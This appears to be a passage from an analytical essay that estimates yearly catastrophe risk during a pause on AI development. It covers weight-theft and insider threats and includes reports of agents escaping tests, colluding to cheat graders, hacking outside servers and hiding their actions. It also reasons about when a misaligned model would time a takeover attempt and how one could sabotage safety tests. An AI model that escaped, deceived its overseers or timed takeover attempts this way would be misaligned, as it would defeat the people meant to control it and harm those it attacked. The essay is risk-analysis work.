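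A hold would make the comparison somewhat better. Sattison warns against reading an overall trend into the reactor reports, because the programme kept changing its models and its criteria for a precursor. The problem is worse for AI, because developers replace the AI systems being studied every few months. If the same systems stayed in use for years, analysts could at least collect comparable data.

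### The attack on Hugging Face

Two reports from 26 August 2026 describe the most serious AI accident so far, an attack by OpenAI's agents. One is OpenAI's own technical report. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who spent six days at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group. They relied heavily on AI to read over a thousand very long transcripts, so their figures are estimates.

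On 8 July, OpenAI started tests of hacking ability using tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and worked together on ways to cheat the program that graded them. Some had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the grading worked. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task and took part anyway.

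The model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. It ran without the safeguards that protect OpenAI's products, because the tests were meant to measure its full ability. OpenAI believes those safeguards would have flagged the activity as unsafe.

OpenAI's timeline also shows how a safeguard can work and still not prevent an accident. On four occasions, staff or monitoring systems noticed that something was wrong:

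- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, an alarm led staff to the hacking tests, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop them.
- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken over a server. OpenAI took it offline and made repairs, then resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again the next day.
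- On 19 July, another alarm led to an investigation, and OpenAI began shutting the tests down.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier episodes as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The episodes are also evidence of how often an alarm fails to stop the agents. Four cases are far too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that 1 in 10 would be optimistic for OpenAI's research systems that summer.

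### Other incidents in 2026

Most of the incidents in the table come from the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) describes those that became public on 5 August from OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body. The table also uses Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* for the settings of the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases.

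| Date of incident | Became public | Outcome | Setting or cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 18 September | Google's Gemini broke into three companies | Security test left connected to the internet |
| 28 May and 9 June | 28 September | Agents tried and failed to hack a Canadian government site | Unknown; the behaviour resembled that of OpenAI's agents |
| 18 June | 24 September | An OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal; no personal data exposed | Unintended actions, according to OpenAI |
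| 18 July | 9 October | Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a murder | Practice tasks on random web pages |
| Summer | 5 August; more on 23 October | Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities to get a person to accept malware | Security test by the UK institute |
| By late July | 30 July | Anthropic's models broke into three organisations | Security tests left connected to the internet |
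| By early August | 5 August | A Meta model changed another company's internal systems | Security test left connected to the internet |
| By early August | 5 August | Two more OpenAI models escaped their tests | Testing |
| Not stated | 25 September | OpenAI's agents used US government sites in unexpected ways | Part of a review of training and testing |

The latest incident with a known date happened at OpenAI on 20 September. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarizes the complaint that California filed on 16 November. The state alleges that an agent escaped during a training run and reached an outside chatbot, even though OpenAI had tightened its security by then. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in. In July, eleven days passed between the agents first reaching the internet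 and the alarm that ended the tests. If the allegations are right, the two incidents resemble the reactor record of 1980 and 1981, when precursors kept occurring but became less dangerous.

No court has tested these claims. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports a response from OpenAI's spokesperson, who said the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI company has identified.

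The cases that Anthropic disclosed in October took place in the summer, and no later cases are known, but it is too early to tell whether accidents continued into the autumn. The Philadelphia tip took 12 weeks to become public, the Medicare incident 14 weeks, and the Google break-ins about four months. A count for any given quarter may be badly incomplete until half a year later.

### How many precursors is that?

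The yearly rate depends on what counts as one accident. The Hugging Face attack could count as one or as 700, one for each agent that took part. Anthropic, Meta and Google together reported break-ins at seven organisations. All three companies traced theirs to tests that wrongly had internet access, and a single contractor, Irregular, ran the tests for Meta and Google. An Irregular spokesperson said that Meta's case involved the same test-environment issue that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. For predicting future accidents, the seven break-ins may therefore count as only one or two faults, which the companies can fix.

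Accidents can also cause further accidents. The alarm on 19 July came from agents running on another unreleased OpenAI model. They had regained control of a server using material that the earlier agents had left behind. Analysts can still add hazards in such cases, as long as they include whatever the first accident makes possible later in the chance assigned to that accident, and don't count the same danger again under the second.

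Companies also disclose incidents unevenly. California alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed 27 cases of lost control but told investigators about more than 80. IBTimes UK points out that this does not mean 80 successful attacks. According to Tom's Guide, OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have affected them. Google confirmed its break-ins only after a newspaper asked about them, and Anthropic found its own by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. The cluster of reports between July and October may therefore partly reflect how hard companies were looking. Agents can also hide what they do. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised their own actions with small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts they checked.

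The reactor programme avoids most of these problems because reporting is compulsory, inspectors work at every plant and the penalties are severe. Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute".

The table below shows the yearly hazard for three counts, treating each as a full year's total. Ten is roughly the number of separate incidents described above. The other two are the public and alleged totals for OpenAI alone.

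| Precursors a year | 1 in 100,000 each | 1 in 1,000 each | 1 in 100 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |
| 27 | 0.03% | 2.7% | 27% |
| 80 | 0.08% | 8% | 80% |

The estimate varies by a factor of 8 depending on the incident count and by a factor of 1,000 depending on the chance that an incident becomes a catastrophe. Even the highest estimate, 80 percent, is compatible with the lack of any catastrophe so far, because one year without a catastrophe rules out only hazards above 3. It still seems far too high, since most of these incidents did little harm and many would have needed several further failures to become irreversible. It is also unrealistic to give every incident the same chance. If the Hugging Face attack had a 1 in 200 chance of ending in catastrophe and 20 lesser incidents had 1 in 10,000 each (again invented figures), the total would be 0.7 percent, with more than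 two thirds of it from the Hugging Face attack.

A thorough investigation of the worst incident is therefore more useful than a complete list of the minor ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause. Answers to those questions would help with step two, though METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. If it is, precursors would give less warning in future, and a model hiding other goals might produce no precursors at all.

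### Which rate to use for a hold

The formulas for the length of a hold use the worldwide hazard per calendar year. Rates per model or per agent-hour (one agent running for one hour) help us estimate it.

A rate per model helps to compare models, for example when developers choose which ones to keep in use. It can't give the yearly hazard, because a hold fixes the models and leaves the number of copies free to grow. A rate per agent-hour can take that growth into account, but only if analysts keep different kinds of work apart:

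h = sum, over kinds of work, of (agent-hours per year) × (precursors per agent-hour) × (chance that a precursor becomes a catastrophe).

The kinds of work that matter most are training, testing and ordinary use. During a hold, there would be less training and testing, while ordinary use would probably grow. But nearly all the 2026 incidents with a known setting arose in training or testing, often with safeguards switched off, and the companies have not traced any of the incidents above to a customer's ordinary use. This may be because the safeguards in finished products work, or because companies have searched their own test records more carefully than their customers' activity. In either case, the 2026 record provides the least evidence about ordinary use, which would make up most of the work during a hold.

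There isn't enough published data to calculate a proper rate per agent-hour, and rates per run vary enormously. Anthropic had three break-ins in 141,000 runs, or about 1 in 47,000. At OpenAI, 700 out of tens of thousands of agents were attackers, or somewhere between 0.7 and 3.5 percent. That is hundreds of times higher, mostly because agents recruited one another. Neither figure applies to ordinary work such as handling invoices, because both companies had told their agents to break into computers as part of the test, which few customers would do.

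Still, the rate per agent-hour shows how much growth matters. Suppose that accidents add a hazard of 0.5 percent in the first year of a hold. If the yearly hazard stays constant, the cumulative hazard after five years is 0.025. If agent-hours double every year and each stays as dangerous, the cumulative hazard is 0.155, which means a 14 percent chance of catastrophe over the five years. Doubling every year is the low end of the growth Kokotajlo expects in the population of AI workers. To keep the yearly hazard constant at that pace, developers would have to halve the danger of each agent-hour every year. Growth could be even more dangerous if large groups of agents do things that small groups cannot, as the 1,200 agents at OpenAI did when they pooled their work.

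## Estimating the yearly rate of weight theft and insider misuse

Outsiders can partly count accidents from the records they leave, but a theft of model weights may leave no record because the thief only makes a copy. Theft alone also doesn't cause catastrophic harm, so an estimate needs both the yearly chance that someone copies the weights and the chance that the copy then leads to such harm. If the first is 5 percent and the second is 20 percent (both invented), theft adds about 1 percentage point to the yearly hazard of a hold.

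### From a stolen copy to a catastrophe

Model weights cost far more to produce than to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the research organization RAND (2024), cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, while running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per 750 words. Thieves can also remove a model's safety training, as Thiergart (2025) points out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres.

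The harm from stolen weights depends on who steals them. A government would probably keep its copy secret and guard it, while a criminal group might publish it. Suppose that governments steal the weights at a rate of 4 percent a year, with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe each time, and that criminals do so at 1 percent a year, with a 60 percent chance. The combined theft rate is 5 percent a year, with an average 20 percent chance of catastrophe per theft. That gives a yearly risk of 1 percentage point, of which criminals account for 0.6. Keeping criminals out is easier than keeping governments out, and in this example it would also remove more risk.

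Nobody can recall a stolen copy, so it remains a risk after the hold ends. Suppose the 20 percent chance of harm is spread evenly over the ten years after a theft. On average, a theft during a five-year hold happens halfway through, so only about a quarter of its risk falls within the hold. A planner who counted only catastrophes during the hold would miss the other three quarters. The simplest fix is to count the whole 20 percent in the year of the theft, as the figure of 1 percent a year does. A theft that has already happened is not in itself a reason to end a hold, because ending it would not bring the copy back.

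Later thefts may add less risk than the first. At these rates, the chance of catastrophe over ten years is 9.5 percent if each thief is a separate danger. It is 7.9 percent if the first thief publishes the weights, because further thefts of the same model then add no risk. Over thirty years, the figures rise to 26 and 16 percent. A hold makes later thefts more likely to be redundant, because the model worth stealing stays the same.

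### Attackers and security levels

RAND's study is still the usual reference for how hard weights are to steal. It draws on interviews with 32 experts and lists 38 ways to obtain weights, from a $180 USB cable that gives remote control of a device to bribery and armed break-ins. It sorts attackers by resources and skill into five classes, OC1 to OC5 (for operational capacity), and defines a matching security level for each.

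| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking groups | 4 |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | 8 |

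The yearly theft rate is the number of attempts per year multiplied by the chance that one attempt succeeds, summed over these classes. Twenty attempts a year with a 1 in 400 chance each would give the 5 percent used above. The number of attempts matters a great deal for SL4 because, according to RAND, the top cyber powers can mount such operations more than 100 times a year.

Even SL5, RAND's highest security level, leaves some risk. RAND defines it as a system that could plausibly be claimed to stop "most" top-priority operations. If that meant a 90 percent chance of withstanding one such operation for two years, the theft rate would still be about 5 percent a year for as long as the operation continued.

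Experts disagree most about how likely the most capable attackers are to succeed. Some experts RAND interviewed thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible.

### How secure the developers are

Developers don't publish their security levels, so the estimates come from people who work with them. In May 2025, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on SL5, thought most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, though some were well below that. A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay in the newsletter Attack Surface AI, placed leading developers broadly at SL3. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that participants in an expert meeting worried that security was falling behind the growing strategic value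 of the weights.

Anthropic adopted its own standard, ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The standard is meant to protect against criminals, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes sophisticated insiders and insiders whom a state has recruited or coerced, according to the policy text quoted in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post that doubts whether the company meets even this standard. Anthropic writes in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, that it cannot guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

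The level of security needed depends on the model. The blog post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* considers SL3 appropriate for current models, because criminals might steal the weights and spread them, though real assurance would take SL5. For the most dangerous models that companies use internally, *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends defences that would stop OC4 attackers. Plan A's main hold would keep AI at top-expert level, and the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* considers protection against nation-states probably necessary by that point. Today's developers would be one or two levels short of that protection.

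The gap will take years to close. Thiergart's task force wanted developers to have the option of SL5 within three years, while a summary of an earlier post, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, gives five years of research and development as a possibility. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026. That month, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks, which SL5 requires for most weight storage, would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes of isolated working environments but had not focused on physical security to match. It aims to harden its systems broadly by July 2027.

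A hold might speed up the adoption of SL4 and SL5. These security levels make research slower and less convenient, so a company that adopts them alone risks falling behind less careful rivals. A hold that binds every developer removes much of that disadvantage and gives security teams a fixed set of models to protect. If the theft rate were 5 percent a year for three years and 1 percent for the next two, theft would add a cumulative hazard of 0.034 over a five-year hold, compared with 0.05 at a constant 5 percent.

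Attackers would have better tools too. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed exploit has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, first author of the RAND study, expects AI to make less well-funded attackers more dangerous. The study's five classes may therefore understate what a criminal group can now do. A hold would stop AI hacking tools from getting much better, but people would still be learning to use the existing ones.

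### Leaks and thefts so far

Most of the known cases did not involve weights. RAND counts at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, from Meta and Mistral. Thiergart describes the Google case, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes the others.

| Company and date | What got out | How |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2023 | Model weights | Leak online |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Private information about its technology | Hacker in the internal messaging system |
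| Mistral, January 2024 | Model weights | Leak that the chief executive confirmed |
| Google, before 2025 | More than 500 documents on chip design | An engineer took them |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Source code of Claude Code, its programming tool | Published by mistake |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Use of an unreleased model, Mythos Preview | Access meant for a contractor |

Only the Google case is known to have led to a conviction. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco found the engineer, Linwei Ding, guilty of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

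The cases differ in how much lasting danger they create. Stolen code or chip designs help a rival build its own model, but the rival still needs data and a lot of computing power. Anthropic could cut off the group that gained access to Mythos Preview because the model was still running on Anthropic's own systems. Meta and Mistral could not undo their leaks. Both had shared their models with outsiders before the leaks, so neither case shows how easily a thief could copy a closely guarded model.

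None of these cases is a confirmed theft of a guarded frontier model's weights, but that is weak evidence of safety. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public. Suppose five companies each went three years without a known theft, for a total of 15 company-years. By the same 3/T rule that applies to years without accidents, that record would rule out rates above 0.2 thefts per company per year if every theft became known, but only rates above 2 if just one in ten did.

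Mandatory reporting would make the record more useful. A policy framework from Anthropic (2026) counts any unauthorized copying of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident", whether or not harm follows. Reports of these incidents would help estimate the yearly rate of weight theft, at least for the thefts that companies notice.

Outsiders can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights, by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) includes a case of it. Guarding the weights does little to prevent distillation, because the attacker only needs to be a customer. It therefore remains possible during a hold as long as the models are still on sale.

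### Three kinds of insider

The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. An insider might steal the weights for a foreign state, misuse the model at work, or, as head of the company, use the model to seize power. Each of these threats needs a separate estimate because a control that stops one may be useless against another.

**Theft on behalf of a state** belongs in the two-stage calculation, because the danger again comes from a copy outside the developer's control. Intelligence agencies can bribe employees, blackmail them, or get their own candidates hired. Governments guard against this by checking employees' backgrounds and telling each one as little as possible. Thiergart argues that US security clearances are too slow for AI companies, which employ many foreigners in roles that would otherwise be hard to fill, and that strict secrecy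 between teams would reduce productivity too much. Lost productivity would matter less during a hold, when companies are no longer racing to build stronger models.

**Unauthorized use by staff** doesn't require stealing the model. Developers keep versions of their models without the usual safeguards for testing and research, and someone with access could use one to plan an attack. Many people can have this access. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people who rated Anthropic's models had access for eleven months without the filters that block help with biological weapons. If one in a million such people tried to build a weapon each year, the yearly chance that someone in a group of 50,000 tried would be about 5 percent. Most attempts would fail, so the yearly chance of a successful attack is much lower.

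Monitoring helps most against insider misuse, which happens on the company's own computers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. The company also wants to have central records of all its critical development work by January 2027, with AI searching them for worrying behaviour by employees and other AI systems.

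**Seizure of power by leaders** is the hardest to estimate. A chief executive or a government can order the controls switched off, or have the model trained to serve them in secret. There is no record of precursors from which to calculate a rate, and stronger defences against outsiders don't reduce this risk. Anthropic's current safety policy recommends that the industry reach SL4 and guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, as *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* discusses. Anthropic says in the policy that it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

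A longer hold gives more leaders the opportunity to misuse the systems. A ten-year hold would span at least two US presidential elections and probably several changes of chief executive at AI companies. Each new leader might be less trustworthy than the people who agreed to the hold.

### How exposure grows with time and access

The risk from ordinary insiders depends on how many people have access and for how long. Suppose 100 people have access to the weights and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of stealing them. Over ten years, that amounts to 1,000 person-years of access and a 9.5 percent chance of at least one theft. If the number of people with access grows by 20 percent a year, the total rises to about 2,600 person-years and the chance to 23 percent.

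Staff turnover adds to this even if the number of posts stays at 100. If a fifth of the staff leave each year, about 300 different people will have had access after ten years. Each new hire is another chance for a foreign agency to place someone, and each person who leaves still knows something about how the defences work. They also know some of the research ideas, which a later RAND report finds far harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people.

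One remedy is to give fewer people access. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others called that unnecessary or unworkable. In the example, cutting access from 100 people to 20 lowers the ten-year chance of theft to 2 percent.

Another remedy is to make access less useful to a thief. At SL3, employees work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. At SL4, hardware limits how fast data can leave. If a theft needs two corrupt employees, and employees become corrupt independently of one another, the yearly chance of theft in the example falls from 1 percent to about 0.005 percent. But an agency that has recruited one employee may well recruit a second, so the real improvement would be smaller.

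During a hold, engineers who train new models would no longer need access to the strongest weights, which makes these restrictions easier to apply. Safety researchers are harder to restrict because they often need the weights to study what happens inside a model. Tighter controls that cut the theft hazard but also slow safety research would lower both h and m, so the best length of hold could move in either direction. Interfaces that let researchers run experiments but not copy the weights would avoid much of this conflict.

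### How much difference a stolen copy makes

The benefit of stealing a model depends on which models the thief could get anyway. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models, which anyone may download, lag about four months behind the best models. If that continued, stealing a model would give the thief about a four-month lead. If the 20 percent chance of harm is spread evenly over ten years, only a thirtieth of it falls within those four months. A theft rate of 5 percent a year would then add about 0.03 percentage points to the yearly chance of harm, instead of 1 percentage point.

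If open models catch up in four months, that is hardly reassuring, because everyone would then have an equally dangerous model. The risk would come from open models instead of theft, and a hold by a few companies would do little to prevent it. The first months after a theft may also be more dangerous than later ones, because defenders have had less time to prepare. The four-month lag is an average for general ability, and it may be longer for the most dangerous skills or for models that companies have never released.

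Under a worldwide freeze that also bans the release of open models at the held level, no legal substitute appears, so the full 1 percent a year counts. A freeze also makes theft more attractive, because a stolen model stays among the strongest in the world for years, whereas today it is out of date within months. At the same level of security, the yearly risk of theft is therefore higher under a worldwide freeze than present conditions would suggest.

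### Openness and the security of weights

Safety research and public oversight both benefit from openness, which can make theft easier. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* compares three arrangements under which development could continue:

- Under **total research transparency**, the public can see nearly all algorithms, code and experiments, while the weights and some training data stay inside guarded data centres.
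- Under **filtered transparency**, researchers and auditors work behind a security boundary. They can come and go, but only redacted reports leave.
- Under **algorithmic security**, the researchers and auditors stay inside and cannot communicate with the outside.

In each case the weights themselves also travel to separate data centres that serve customers, so those need guarding as well.

The plan estimates how much algorithmic progress would leak, though the people who wrote it say they are not security experts. One of them has separately estimated the share of weights defended and how much of all AI progress secret projects could then use.

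| Arrangement | Algorithmic progress leaked | Weights defended | Total progress leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 90% | 38% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 99% | 24% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 99.9% | 7% |

The last column counts equally the progress from algorithms and the progress from computing power, which is embodied in the model weights. For total transparency, it is half of 67 percent plus half of 10 percent. Nearly all the leakage in every row comes from algorithms, so better protection of the model weights alone would hardly change the total.

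The paper favours total transparency despite the leaks. It argues that bad regulation is a bigger danger than secret projects, and that outside researchers would catch mistakes that a small group of officials and company employees would miss. It also argues that openness makes it harder for companies and governments to abuse their power. Transparency is therefore one of the few measures that reduce the danger from leaders, even though it makes outside theft easier.

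To protect the weights, the plan limits all data leaving the research data centres to about one megabyte per second and copies it to a public database. Stealing a one-terabyte model at full speed would take about 12 days and use the whole channel in public view. A thief who could hide stolen data in 1 percent of the traffic would need 3.2 years, which is too slow to be worthwhile when models go out of date in months but might work during a five-year hold. However, leading models are probably several terabytes and would take proportionately longer.

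If we take the 90, 99 and 99.9 percent figures as the chance that the weights stay safe for ten years, the yearly theft rates are about 1 percent, 0.1 percent and 0.01 percent. With a 20 percent chance that a theft causes harm, total transparency adds 0.21 percent a year to the hazard and filtered transparency adds 0.02 percent. A modest gain in research can outweigh this difference. In the earlier worked example (A = 0.357, m = 0.2), raising the research yield from 0.2 to 0.21 removes an extra 0.003 of hazard in the first year, while the additional theft adds 0.002. This comparison leaves out the leaked algorithms, which could matter more than the weights if a secret project had enough computing power to use them.

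## Whether undetected misalignment adds risk every year

It makes sense to express the risk of theft as a yearly rate, because a thief can copy the weights on any day of a hold. Hidden misalignment may work differently, because a model that developers leave unchanged presumably either has dangerous goals from the start or never has them. Keeping that model for another year would not make it more likely to have them.

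### The ceiling on one model's risk

Suppose that a model has dangerous goals with probability p, and that a model with such goals acts on them at a rate of b a year. If acting always leads to catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe within t years is

p(1 − e^(−bt)).

Suppose the AI systems have undetected misalignment with probability p, and misaligned systems cause a catastrophe at a rate of b per year. The cumulative risk after t years is then p(1 − e^(−bt)), which never exceeds p, however long the hold lasts. With invented values of 10 percent for p and 0.3 for b, the risk is 2.6 percent after one year and 9.5 percent after ten. A constant risk of 2.6 percent a year would reach 23 percent after ten years.

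The yearly hazard falls because each quiet year makes it less likely that the model is dangerous. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it has dangerous goals after t quiet years is

p·e^(−bt) / (1 − p + p·e^(−bt)).

In the example, the chance that the model is dangerous drops from 10 percent to 2.4 percent after five quiet years. The yearly hazard is this chance multiplied by b, so it drops from 3 percent to 0.7 percent. Quiet years are much weaker evidence of safety if a misaligned model acts rarely. With b at 0.03, the chance that the model is dangerous is still 7.6 percent after ten quiet years, and the yearly hazard stays close to 0.3 percent.

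The ceiling makes long holds look much better. In the earlier worked example (A = 0.357, m = 0.2), with a constant hazard of 3 percent a year, the best hold lasted 4.3 years, and a ten-year hold left a total risk of 29.4 percent. If the same initial 3 percent comes entirely from one model with p at 10 percent and b at 0.3, a ten-year hold leaves a total risk of 13.8 percent. Waiting longer never raises the total risk in this case, because the hazard of holding falls faster than the benefit of research.

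On this view, hidden misalignment is closer to a step risk, which is taken once, than to a state risk, which builds up over time. The developers took the risk when they trained the model, and holding its capability steady only gives any misalignment time to show.

### New versions and new uses

The ceiling applies to a single, unchanged model doing the same kind of work throughout. But during a real hold, developers would probably retrain their models to fix faults, build cheaper ones at the permitted level, and connect them to new tools.

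Suppose a developer replaces its model every year, and each replacement has an independent 10 percent chance of having dangerous goals. The risk is then a constant 2.6 percent a year, or 23 percent over ten years. If the old models stay in use alongside the new ones, the ten-year risk is 53 percent.

Successive models from one company are unlikely to be independent, since they share data and training methods. One simple assumption is a 50 percent chance that all versions share the same goals and a 50 percent chance that they are independent. With yearly replacement, the ten-year risk is then about 16 percent.

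OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that a new version can be worse than the last. OpenAI planned to release it in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests and tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. It was also less likely to give up on difficult work, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorized actions. OpenAI planned to keep the same base model for later versions and train it further to reward the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Developers could do the same during a hold, and each round of retraining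 could introduce new faults as well as remove old ones.

The tests caught the problem before release, so the case is also evidence that testing works. The danger during a hold comes from flawed versions that pass the tests.

New versions can add risk even when they don't raise the highest level of capability. Anthropic already had more capable models when it released Claude Sonnet 5. The model's *System Card* (2026), a report on its tests, rates its misalignment risk as very low but higher than that of previous Sonnet models. Anthropic published at least three more system cards for new models over the next twelve weeks. At that pace, a five-year hold could include dozens of new versions.

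A model's trouble-free record is therefore a reason to keep using it. In the example, a model that has run for five years without trouble has a 2.4 percent chance of being dangerous, while an untested replacement has a 10 percent chance. Replacing it would make sense only if better training and testing brought the new model's chance below 2.4 percent, or if the old model had some other serious fault.

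Even a model with fixed weights can meet new situations, so misalignment that appears only in some situations could go unnoticed for years until someone gives the model a task that triggers it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) calls this kind of misalignment context-dependent and distinguishes it from pervasive misalignment. The report describes unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment as very unlikely. For the context-dependent kind, it claims only that the expected harm is low, and it acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

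The risk also depends on the number of developers. In an essay on restraining AI development, Carlsmith points out that one developer's failure at alignment may not be fully correlated with another's, so each could add to the risk. If five developers each kept one model, and each model had an independent 10 percent chance of dangerous goals, the chance that at least one model had such goals would be 41 percent, and the total risk could be no higher than that.

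### When a misaligned model would act

A constant rate of acting, b, is convenient but may be wrong. A model that plans ahead would have reasons to choose its moment.

Suppose that a misaligned model can make only one attempt to seize control, because its developers would shut it down or retrain it if it failed. If its chance of success is 5 percent today and would be 10 percent next year, waiting improves its prospects as long as the chance that developers replace it in the meantime is below 50 percent. In general, the model does better to wait if next year's chance of success, multiplied by the chance that it is still in use by then, is higher than today's.

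A hold could encourage a misaligned model to wait before acting. Developers currently replace their best models within months, but during a hold the same model could stay in use for years. Over that time it would gain access to more systems, and people would come to rely on it. A model that predicted its successors would share its goals would have even less reason to act early.

Other features of a hold would give a misaligned model reason to act early. Safety research might soon expose it, or developers might plan to retrain it. If developers announced when the hold would end, the risk could be concentrated just before that date, because the model would expect a stronger one to replace it.

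These arguments assume that a model can keep to one plan across many separate tasks, which may be too much to expect of systems just below the dangerous level. If each copy decides for itself when to act, one may act too early. With millions of copies at work, the yearly risk might then be roughly constant after all.

The table compares four patterns, again with a 10 percent chance of dangerous goals and the assumption that every attempt succeeds.

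| Pattern | Risk after 1 year | Risk after 5 years | Risk after 10 years | Chance that the current model is dangerous after 5 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model that acts at a rate of 0.3 a year | 2.6% | 7.8% | 9.5% | 2.4% |
| One model that acts early, at a rate of 2 a year | 8.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% | Almost 0% |
| One model that waits seven years, then acts | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
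| A new, independent model every year, acting at a rate of 0.3 | 2.6% | 12.3% | 23.1% | 10.0% |

If a misaligned model would act early, shortening a hold from ten years to two prevents almost none of the risk from undetected misalignment. If it would wait seven years, ending the hold after six prevents all of that risk, but only if the developers retire the model. Five years without an incident are therefore reassuring only if a misaligned model would have acted by then, and developers cannot tell from those years alone whether it would have.

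A model could also do something during the hold that causes harm only later. In a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI describes how a model could weaken the safety measures for future models by altering test results or misleading researchers about experiments, in work that looks ordinary and causes no immediate harm. This would increase the hazard still ahead (A), and someone who counted only disasters during the hold would miss it.

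### Models too weak to take over

These figures all assume that a model acting on dangerous goals causes a catastrophe. A hold is meant to keep AI too weak for that to be likely. If only one attempt in five succeeded, and a model got only one attempt, the ten-year risk from a single model would fall from 9.5 percent to 1.9 percent. A failed attempt would also warn everyone else.

A failed attempt could still do great harm, though. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (December 2026) reported on a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The result suggests that a model could seriously damage important computer systems well before it could take control of the world. It doesn't show that these models could break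 into any well-protected organization, because AISI ran them without their safeguards and nobody was actively defending the network.

Most damage of this kind would be recoverable, so it doesn't count as catastrophe in the sense used here and should have its own estimate. Some could still become irreversible, for example if an attack on military systems set off a nuclear war.

### Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low"

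Anthropic is unusual in publishing regular ratings of its misalignment risk. In the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that autonomous actions by its models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. In April 2026, Anthropic again rated the risk very low for Mythos Preview, but said it was higher than for previous models.

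Claude Opus 5, released in July, was still in the "very low" risk category, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports no new concerning alignment properties. The August risk report raised the rating to low, a change that Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes to the summer's cybersecurity incidents. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also gave the risk as low.

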